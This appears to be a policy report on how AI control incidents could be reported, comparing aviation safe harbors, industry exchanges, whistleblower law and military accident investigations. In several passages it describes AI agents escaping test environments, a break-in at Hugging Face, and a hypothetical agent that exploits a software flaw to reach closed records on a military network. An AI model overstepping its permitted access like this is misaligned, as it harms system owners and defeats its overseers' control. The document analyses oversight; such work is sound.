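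A waiver also has value only if a violation might be discovered without a report. Suppose that the penalty for a violation is 100 and that reporting it costs the company 5, counting staff time and the chance of a leak. With a full waiver, reporting is worthwhile only if the authorities would discover the violation on their own more than 5% of the time. If the waiver covers half the penalty, the threshold rises to 10%, because reporting then saves the company only 50 when the violation is discovered. Controllers and radar operators monitor pilots. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot's essay about AI reporting, pointed out that an AI oversight body has no comparable way to observe developers and would depend on the evidence they volunteer. A safe harbor would therefore work better alongside audits or other means of detection than in place of them.

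*Somebody will use the reports.* NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, but regulators and airlines have often acted on the information it passed on. For example, ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity by flight crews during critical phases of flight. For AI, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress set up a voluntary reporting hub that would not punish companies, probably at NIST, and estimated that it would cost $10–25 million a year.

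*The lessons are worth the loss of accountability.* A safe harbor may shield negligence, but aviation rules limit this risk by excluding deliberate violations and accidents. OpenAI's case shows how such exclusions might work for AI. Under rules like the FAA's, OpenAI could have earned protection by reporting the escapes from its test environment within 10 days of seeing them in late May. The later break-in at Hugging Face would have been excluded as an accident. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to report the escapes in early June, while a warning could still have helped others. It is harder to say whether its decision to continue the test was "inadvertent", because a company's staff may each know only part of what is going wrong.

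Another objection is that the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. In February 2026 airline and air taxi pilots sent ASRS 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260, a gap that reflects who files reports as well as who encounters problems. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter aviation safety group, describes a fall in reports to a similar program from 210 in January to 146 in June. The group thought safety might have improved, but it also suspected that fewer people were taking part. In 2012 the health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed. Staff had not considered most of the missed events reportable. Developers who apply their own criteria for a "significant" control incident could miss events for the same reason.

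Confidential reporting also requires the public to trust a system whose reports it cannot see. When the Dutch broadcaster RTL requested aviation reports connected with the downing of Flight MH17 over Ukraine, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that Regulation 376/2014 gives neither the public nor the media a right to them, even on a matter of obvious public interest. Economists expect companies that stay silent to face pressure because people will think worse of them, but anonymity removes that pressure by hiding which companies have reported.

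### Washington's offer of November 2026

The Trump administration has moved toward a safe harbor but has not yet created one. At a White House meeting on 12 November, its AI task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official, who said that existing policies on cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they must report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

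EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes the meeting more cautiously, saying that members discussed possible approaches but adopted no rule or new legal protection. It reports that members wanted operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

An agency that follows the advice can limit its own enforcement, but it cannot stop a private lawsuit or a state prosecution. To offer something like the FAA's waiver, it would also have to set a filing deadline, list the exclusions and keep the reports from its enforcement staff.

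The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing to a statutory safe harbor. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures with one another or with the government in the way the Act prescribes. It also exempts what they share with the government from public records requests. Indicators include software flaws and methods of defeating a security control, so in the test case the Act might cover a description of the flaw in the file-management program. It fits the rest of the incident poorly because the staff's instructions, the model's reasoning and the six-hour delay reveal little about an attacker's methods, and an agent that misuses an account it legitimately holds may leave no threat indicator.

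Companies can't count on the Act remaining in force either. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, which has led to a deadlock (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the Act only briefly (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

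### Six developers cannot hide in a crowd

ASRS protects individuals, who are hard to identify among many others. NASA notes that its reports come from people, not business entities. Most AI proposals expect companies to report, and there are so few frontier developers that a reporting company could be easier to identify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had six members in May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

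Removing names from a report protects the reporter less when there are few possible reporters. Suppose a report contains no names but keeps one detail that is true of one in ten possible reporters, such as a pilot's type of aircraft or a developer's unusual way of isolating its test environment. Among 100,000 airline pilots, about 10,000 would match. Among six developers, the chance that none of the other five matches is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the detail would identify the company more often than not. The table extends the calculation to reports with more such details, assuming the details are independent, and adds a group of 120 organizations for comparison.

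| Details left in the report | Matching pilots out of 100,000 | Matching organizations out of 120 | Matching developers out of 6 | Chance that only one developer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 120 | 6 | 0% |
| 1 | about 10,000 | about 13 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 2 | about 1,000 | about 2 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 3 | about 100 | about 1 | 1.005 | 99.5% |

The match counts are averages and include the true reporter. A reader would also have to know which company each detail fits. Rivals, suppliers and former employees often would know this, even when the general public would not.

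Useful AI incident reports need a lot of detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. The list includes the agent's memory, its tools, its level of autonomy and the sequence of steps that led to the incident. The experts also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. An exchange that stored such reports from every major developer would be an attractive target.

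One remedy is to publish a lesson only after several companies have reported the same kind of failure. The small number of developers also limits this remedy. If each of six developers has a 30% chance of suffering a given failure in a year, the chance that at least three do is about 26%. A rule requiring three reports would delay most such lessons by more than a year, and a lesson from a failure that only one developer had suffered might never be published.

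In the test case, a receiving office would also need cleared staff just to read the report. It could still usefully warn the maker of the file-management program, as ASRS routinely does in aviation. Many people find flaws in widely sold software, so the warning need not mention an AI agent or a military network, and the maker could confirm the flaw by testing its own product. A warning about the model itself would be harder to disguise, and other customers could not confirm it as easily.

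### What the industry's own exchanges have achieved

If companies cannot be anonymous to one another, they can share openly within a closed group, as INPO's members do. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to do this in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers exploitable flaws in frontier models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. The Forum also created legal protections for intellectual property and against antitrust problems, since competitors who exchange information can be suspected of collusion.

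The agreement is voluntary and has no separate category for incidents. A control incident could qualify because it reveals a flaw or a dangerous degree of autonomy. A manager's decision to let a test continue after a warning fits none of the categories well, although other developers could learn a lot from it.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither document gives the number of reports or describes a failure that one member avoided because another had warned it. Both predate the escapes that OpenAI saw in late May, so they can't show how the exchange performed in the serious incidents that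 followed. In May the Forum was still planning to extend sharing to other frontier developers and exploring how to include governments.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would go further. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, put the draft out for comment on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents ASRS as a precedent and names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. Members would report unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the timetable:

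- a warning to affected organizations as soon as possible;
- a confidential report to SAFE within four business days;
- a preliminary public report within 30 days, when appropriate;
- an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it held. An Nvidia vice president compared the software that records an agent's actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison conflates two aviation systems. ASRS relies on voluntary written reports, while accident investigators read flight recorders and have legal powers that SAFE would not have. A later examiner could still check the preserved records.

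SAFE lacks two of the features that made ASRS work. It has no formal safe harbor, although another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. It also has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organizations would run the exchange and governments could take part only as observers. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote the CircleID essay, once reported his own airspace violation to ASRS and trusted it partly because NASA had no commercial stake in the outcome. He proposes that SAFE keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, and that the company whose system failed should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

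A coalition of 120 gives its members somewhat more anonymity than a forum of six, but the extra members are mostly companies that use, host or secure AI systems. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, did not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. In September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

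## Employees who report against their employer's wishes

A whistleblower reports something that the employer would rather keep quiet, whereas a pilot who writes to ASRS uses a channel that the regulator set up and airlines accept. Whistleblowers may have read the log or attended the meeting, so they can reveal what an official account left out. In July, for example, anyone at OpenAI who knew about the escapes in late May could have told officials that warnings had preceded the break-in at Hugging Face.

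Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, distinguish disclosures to the employer, to a government body and to the public. US law often protects people who report to their employer or the government, but it rarely protects those who give secrets to the press.

### Taking classified evidence to Congress

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees but excludes those in intelligence agencies. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, traces the separate system that Congress built for them. It began with the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets employees and contractors of these agencies bring an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term covers a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, as well as false statements to Congress, but not disagreements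 over policy. A complaint takes the following route:

1. The employee takes it to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and, if so, send it to the head of the agency.
3. The head has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions for protecting classified material.

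By law, a credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks. In August 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general judged that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president was credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it by the seven-day deadline. White House lawyers had told him that executive privilege covered much of it, and the Justice Department concluded that it was not legally an urgent concern. The committees received it about a month after the inspector general's finding. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what is urgent, but that does not settle what happens when a president claims privilege.

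The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. President Obama issued a directive against retaliation in 2012, and Congress wrote the protections into law in 2014. Contractors gained similar protection only in 2018, five years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked classified documents and claimed that official channels offered no protection to someone in his position. Agencies now may not fire or demote people, or revoke their clearances, for a proper disclosure to a supervisor, an inspector general or the intelligence committees.

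The law does not protect someone who gives classified information to a journalist, even if the wrongdoing is real. It protects disclosures only through channels that limit the information to people authorized to have it, and adversaries can read what a newspaper publishes. The source risks the usual penalties for revealing classified information.

Even whistleblowers who follow the rules may find it hard to enforce their protections. Someone who loses a clearance must first appeal within the agency. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What Are My IC Protections?*, the employee may then request a review by a panel of three outside inspectors general, but has no right to a review. If the panel meets, it has 270 days to decide. DeVine notes that the agency head may reject the panel's recommendation, and that the law does not let the employee challenge the loss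 of a clearance in court.

### Showing trade secrets to an official or a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers including the secret in a court filing that is sealed from the public, but it does not cover disclosures to the press or to competitors.

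The words "violation of law" limit the immunity, because much of what worries AI employees is lawful. A developer that trains a model carelessly, for example, may have broken no statute. The immunity also applies to trade secret claims but does not mention breach of contract, so a company might still sue over a confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report wrongdoing to the government, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will do so.

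Wilson and colleagues argue that whistleblowers often need not reveal a trade secret. For example, an employee can report that a model failed a test without explaining the developer's secret testing method. This works well for a warning but less well for a dispute over causes, where the details of training may be the evidence.

### What AI employees have now

The present debate began in 2024, when OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained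 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That same month, Anthropic committed to an anonymous internal channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But a company can change its own policy, and employees may not know about it or trust it. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government channel and believed using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

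Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The 2026 incidents described earlier all fell far below that threshold.

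In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of AI Act breaches. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the directive does not override national rules on classified information.

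No US federal law yet specifically protects whistleblowers who work in AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had done nothing illegal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, they could take their warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their bosses, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if they suffered retaliation. As of early June 2026, LegisLetter listed no action on the bill since its referral to a committee in May 2025.

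Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment can become law only if both chambers accept it. Any proposal that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will expire.

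### An engineer with two duties of secrecy

Suppose one of the developer's engineers maintains the model on the military command's classified network. She holds a clearance and has signed the company's confidentiality agreement. In its report, the command blames the flaw in the file-management program, but she has read the log and knows how the developer trained the model. She believes the agent looked for a flaw because its training had rewarded finishing tasks above all else. To make her case, she needs both the log, which is classified, and the training records, which are trade secrets.

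The 1998 Act may not help her, because a summary of aircraft parts is probably not an "intelligence activity". DeVine reads a later amendment as letting the intelligence community's inspector general receive reports about national security activities more generally, but the definition of an urgent concern still refers to intelligence.

A separate law for employees of defense contractors suits her better. It forbids reprisals for reporting certain problems to an inspector general, a member of Congress or an official who oversees the contract, among others. The problems include gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to the contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The table shows what she could give to each recipient.

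| Recipient | The classified log | The training records |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | Yes, in confidence, if she suspects a violation of law |
| Congressional committee | Yes, through its secure procedures | Probably, on the same condition |
| Managers at the developer | Only those with a clearance and a need to know | Yes, if they are allowed to see them |
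| Her own lawyer | No, unless the government grants access | Yes, in confidence, if she suspects a violation of law |
| California's attorney general | No | Probably, if she suspects a violation of law |
| A journalist | No | No |

The Defense Department's inspector general is her safest choice, since that office has cleared investigators and can demand documents from both the command and its contractor. She should take as little material as possible, because copying the log onto her own laptop could be a crime even if she meant to give it to the inspector general. She can instead identify the system, the date and the relevant training run, and let the investigators obtain the records themselves. The trade secret immunity does not excuse breaking into company files, so she should rely on records her job already lets her see.

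It is less clear whether the law protects a complaint about this kind of conduct. If the developer knowingly told the command that training had played no part, it may have made a criminal false statement, and the trade secret immunity would probably apply. If nobody asked about training and the developer stayed silent, she may struggle to name a law that anyone broke. She could argue that the model poses a substantial and specific danger, but nobody was hurt and she can't say where it will next misbehave. Grassley's bill would help because it also covers dangers to national security. California's law probably would not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

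Her lawyer could advise her on the training records but could not read the log without the government's permission, so she may have to decide without full legal advice whether to report.

The developer's customer, the command, could also ask the developer to take her off the contract. Current law forbids the developer to punish her at an official's request, unless the request is a binding order that the official has authority to give. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would remove that exception and let investigators propose discipline for the official, according to the text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The Act would also prevent employers from using arbitration agreements to keep such cases out of court.

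The Senate passed the bill in May. The House debated an amended version on 30 November but postponed the vote, as Bureaucracy Times reported in *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The Senate's text covers contractors of intelligence agencies, whom the current law largely excludes. A separate bill that the House passed in July left those contractors out, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. The difference would affect the engineer if she worked for an intelligence agency instead of a supply command.

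### Mistakes, leaks and reprisals

The engineer could be wrong. She may not know that the developer changed the training months ago, or that the command described the real cause in a classified annex. The laws allow for this by requiring reasonable belief rather than proof, and an investigator can check her report before anyone acts on it.

Complaints can be useful even if many are mistaken. Suppose 20 of 100 incident reports omit an important cause. Insiders complain about half of these omissions and also wrongly complain about 10% of the 80 complete reports. Officials then receive 18 complaints, of which 10 are correct. If they checked 18 reports at random instead, they would find fewer than four omissions on average.

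Companies and agencies also fear leaks, because each additional person who receives a secret could mishandle it. Wilson and colleagues know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets, but they are campaigning for stronger whistleblower protection, and a quiet leak to a rival might never be discovered. DeVine makes the more persuasive point that people who trust the official channel are arguably more likely to use it, and so to keep classified information safe. One AI employee in the survey thought that telling journalists anonymously might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a structured channel.

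Retaliation is harder to address. The same survey quotes an employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal, which are difficult to prove. Even when an employee is dismissed, the reason can be unclear. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the firing.

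Legal remedies can also come too late. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing, and his case was still open when he died about three years later. Wilson and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. That would speed up compensation but would not hide the engineer's identity. An inspector general must generally keep her name confidential, yet so few people have seen both the log and the training records that the command could probably guess who had complained. Many employees in her position will stay silent, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an official report is complete.

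If she comes forward and the inspector general confirms her account, the finding may be classified. Another agency running the same model would then learn about the training problem only if someone authorized to share the finding chose to.

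## How classified programs learn from accidents, and what changes with AI

The US armed forces investigate a serious aircraft crash twice. The first investigation is meant to prevent another crash, and the service keeps much of the report to itself. The second produces an account for families, courts and the press. This separates learning from accountability, two goals that Wei and Heim found hard to combine in one system.

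### One crash, two investigations

In the Air Force, a safety investigation board starts work first. It interviews the crew, mechanics and the manufacturer's engineers without putting them under oath. It can promise that the service will use what they say only to prevent accidents, never for lawsuits or discipline. Its report has a factual part, which includes flight data, maintenance records and tests on the wreckage, and a part protected by safety privilege, which holds the confidential statements and the board's deliberations and conclusions.

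An accident investigation board then conducts its own investigation. It receives the factual part but not the privileged part, so it has to interview witnesses again, without any promise of confidentiality. Its president gives an opinion on the cause, and the Air Force normally publishes the report. Federal law bars the use of that opinion as evidence in lawsuits over the crash.

The federal appeals court in Washington approved the privilege in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). Machin, the only survivor of a B-25 bomber crash, was suing United Aircraft over the plane's propellers and wanted the Air Force's investigation report. The Air Force argued that witnesses who feared blame would hold back, that investigators would then miss causes, and that more crews would die. The court agreed, and protected the confidential statements and any conclusions that relied on them. But the Air Force had not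 needed to promise confidentiality to get the factual findings of the mechanics who had examined the wreckage, and the court let Machin have those.

In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Freedom of Information Act could not be used to get around the privilege. A pilot injured while ejecting from an F-106 had sued the makers of his ejection equipment. They wanted the confidential statements that he and the airman who maintained his parachute had given to safety investigators. When they could not get the statements through the lawsuit, they requested them under the Act. The Court reasoned that if it allowed this, anyone could use a records request to obtain what a court would withhold. Both decisions accepted the Air Force's claim that witnesses would say less without a promise of confidentiality.

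The published report has its own weakness, which is that the service is reporting on itself. In 2010 an F-22 crashed in Alaska, killing its pilot, after a malfunction cut off his main oxygen supply. The Air Force's accident board blamed the pilot. In 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the facts in the report did not support this finding, but the Air Force stood by it.

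### When the aircraft or its mission is secret

Classification restricts who may know about an aircraft at all, which is a separate problem from the fear of blame that safety privilege addresses. A board with the right clearances can investigate a secret aircraft much as it would any other and send its findings to everyone in the program. Classification limits the public account more, because the Air Force can classify any part of it. After a pilot died on a Nevada range in September 2017, the Air Force released his name but said the type of aircraft was classified.

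Secrecy can also hide ordinary negligence. In 1948 a B-29 testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, citing military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The Air Force later declassified the report, and one engineer's daughter found a copy in 2000. It described engine trouble and a failure to fit heat shields that the Air Force had ordered, but gave no technical details of the secret equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court declined to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force's secrecy claim could have referred to the mission and the aircraft, which the report did discuss.

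### A submarine that changed the Navy

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test in the Atlantic on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses. It concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the reactor had then shut down. The Navy published this conclusion within months but classified most of the testimony.

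Before the last voyage, the shipyard had used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints. About 14% fell below standard, but the yard did not test the rest.

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification program for the parts of a submarine that keep water out or let the vessel surface after flooding. Builders have to prove the condition of each of these parts with "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Auditors inspect the shipyards and then the finished submarine. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement unless separate technical and safety officials agree.

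The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now, but it has lost only one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better technology and a smaller fleet must explain part of the improvement, but the record is still impressive.

Most of the inquiry's records stayed secret until 2020, when the Navy began releasing them in bulk after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued. Some analysts of the underwater sound recordings now argue that an electrical failure came first and that no major flooding happened until the hull collapsed. SUBSAFE could succeed even if the inquiry was wrong about the order of events, because the Navy also improved the system that blows water out of the ballast tanks and that had failed to bring *Thresher* up.

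### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a less successful record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified files and interviews about US nuclear forces. He found a series of near misses that were barely known outside the units involved. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on the fence. In the resulting alert, faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the alarm for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

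Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In 1979, exercise data again reached live warning screens, this time at the headquarters of North American air defense.

Sagan gives four reasons why organizations fail to learn from such events. The causes are often ambiguous. Leaders look for an explanation that protects them, and operators who expect blame leave things out of their reports. Secrecy makes these three problems worse by keeping information from other units as well as from outsiders.

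A recurring failure is harder to notice when reports are divided among programs. Suppose the same failure happens six times in a year, distributed at random among five programs, and that an office suspects a pattern once it has seen three cases. An office that received every report would notice the pattern. If the programs do not share reports, the chance that at least one of them sees three or more cases is 48%.

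No US nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Sagan's critics can argue that the safeguards must therefore have been fairly good, but Sagan attributed part of the record to luck. Good safeguards are hard to tell from luck when the feared event has never happened, and the same will be true of the worst AI accidents.

### A uranium spill marked for official use

On 6 March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Nuclear Fuel Services, a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for Navy reactors. Some of it ran across the floor near an elevator pit. If enough had collected in one place, it could have started a nuclear chain reaction and killed a worker.

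The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the spill and ordered changes at the plant. The public learned of the spill about a year later, when the NRC described it in a report to Congress. In 2004 the NRC had agreed with the naval reactors office to mark documents about the plant "Official Use Only", and had removed more than 1,700 of them from public view. The label is not a classification, and it was meant to keep useful details from terrorists. But it also hid the NRC's order against the company, so neighbors could not exercise their right to request a hearing on it. After members of Congress complained, the NRC published the order and offered a hearing.

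### Why the results differed

| Case | Who outside the unit knew | Who needed the lesson | Who checked the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thresher* | Everyone knew of the loss; Congress held hearings | The Navy and its shipyards | Separate auditors, on every submarine |
| Nuclear near misses | Often nobody | Several commands that shared little | Usually the command involved |
| Tennessee spill | The regulator | The plant, its regulator and its neighbors | The regulator |

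The *Thresher* inquiry could stay secret because nearly everyone who had to act on it was already allowed to know. The Navy owned the design, paid the shipyards and could keep a submarine in port. It also could not deny that the accident had happened. In the near misses Sagan studied, the unit at fault often controlled the only account, and the units that could have used the lesson had no access to it. The Tennessee case falls between the two, because a regulator with access forced repairs, but the people at risk could not judge either the company or the regulator.

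The three cases suggest what to look for in a secret AI program: whether anyone outside the responsible unit learns of an incident, whether the people who can prevent a repeat are cleared to know about it, and whether a separate body checks the repair. Congress later created such a body for the nuclear weapons plants, a safety board with cleared staff. Three cases cannot prove a rule, however, and people remember SUBSAFE partly because it worked.

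### Frontier models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which handles information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7, which is for more sensitive work.

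An official has since confirmed that some of the models are in use, which the agreements alone did not show. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who said in September that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. Users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had received newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Defense Department had dropped Anthropic after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

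It is less clear how many of these models act as agents. The War Department said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, but one official told Vincent in September that he could not build agents there. The department and the official may have meant different things by "agent". GenAI.mil is also an unclassified tool, so neither statement covers what agents do on secret networks.

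The government decides who may read the logs on its classified networks, and the developer and the cloud company that hosts the model can see them only through cleared staff. When OpenAI announced its agreement in February, it said its cleared staff would stay involved. That would give the developer some view of failures, but those employees could not share what they saw with uncleared colleagues who train the model. Even the contracts are hard to see, and The Intercept had to sue for the records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

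A developer that learns of a fault may also be unable to fix it quickly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule protects troops from a supplier switching off a system in wartime, but a fix that commercial customers such as banks already have may need an official's approval before it reaches a classified network.

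### Which duties would catch an incident

Several existing rules could apply to the test case, in which an agent breaks into closed records on a military network.

| Duty | What triggers it | Does it cover the test case? |
|---|---|---|
| Military rules on cyber incidents | Unauthorized access to a military network | Probably, as a cyber incident |
| Defense contractors' 72-hour cyber reporting | A breach of a contractor's own unclassified systems that affects defense information | No, the network belongs to the command |
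| Security rules for cleared contractors | Loss or compromise of classified information in a contractor's care | Probably not |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in weapon systems | No, the agent summarizes spare parts |
| Inspectors general | A complaint, or their own decision to investigate | Only if someone prompts them |
| Notice to Congress of security failures | A failure that the defense secretary thinks likely to cause significant harm | Probably not, since no data left the network |

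The command's network defenders would therefore probably hear about the exploit. Their form would cover how the intruder got in and which machines it reached, but it might have no place to record why an authorized agent decided to break a rule.

DOD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures, but the guidelines are for weapons. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described that update as pending.

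NSPM-11 also called for a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and for a classified annex. Both were due in early September. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its instructions. The definition covers degraded performance, data loss and spillage, including malfunctions and attacks. The agent in the test case lost no data and finished its task, so an official could argue that its performance had not degraded. The annex may contain a better rule, but only people with clearances can read it.

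In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as an attempt to build trust in technology the government does not control. He notes that it brings testing inside the national security agencies and holds commanders accountable. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds that the memorandum continues more of President Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that outsiders will trust this administration to carry it out. If commanders are accountable mainly to their superiors, an incident report will go up the same chain of command that chose to deploy the agent.

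Two bills would add specific duties. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in June, counts "unauthorized autonomous action" among reportable incidents if it poses a significant risk and the department did not already know of the behavior. The defense secretary would have seven days to notify the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The notice would cover what happened, which model was involved, the likely impact and the planned repairs. It would also have to describe the means of a compromise, but not why a model acted as it did.

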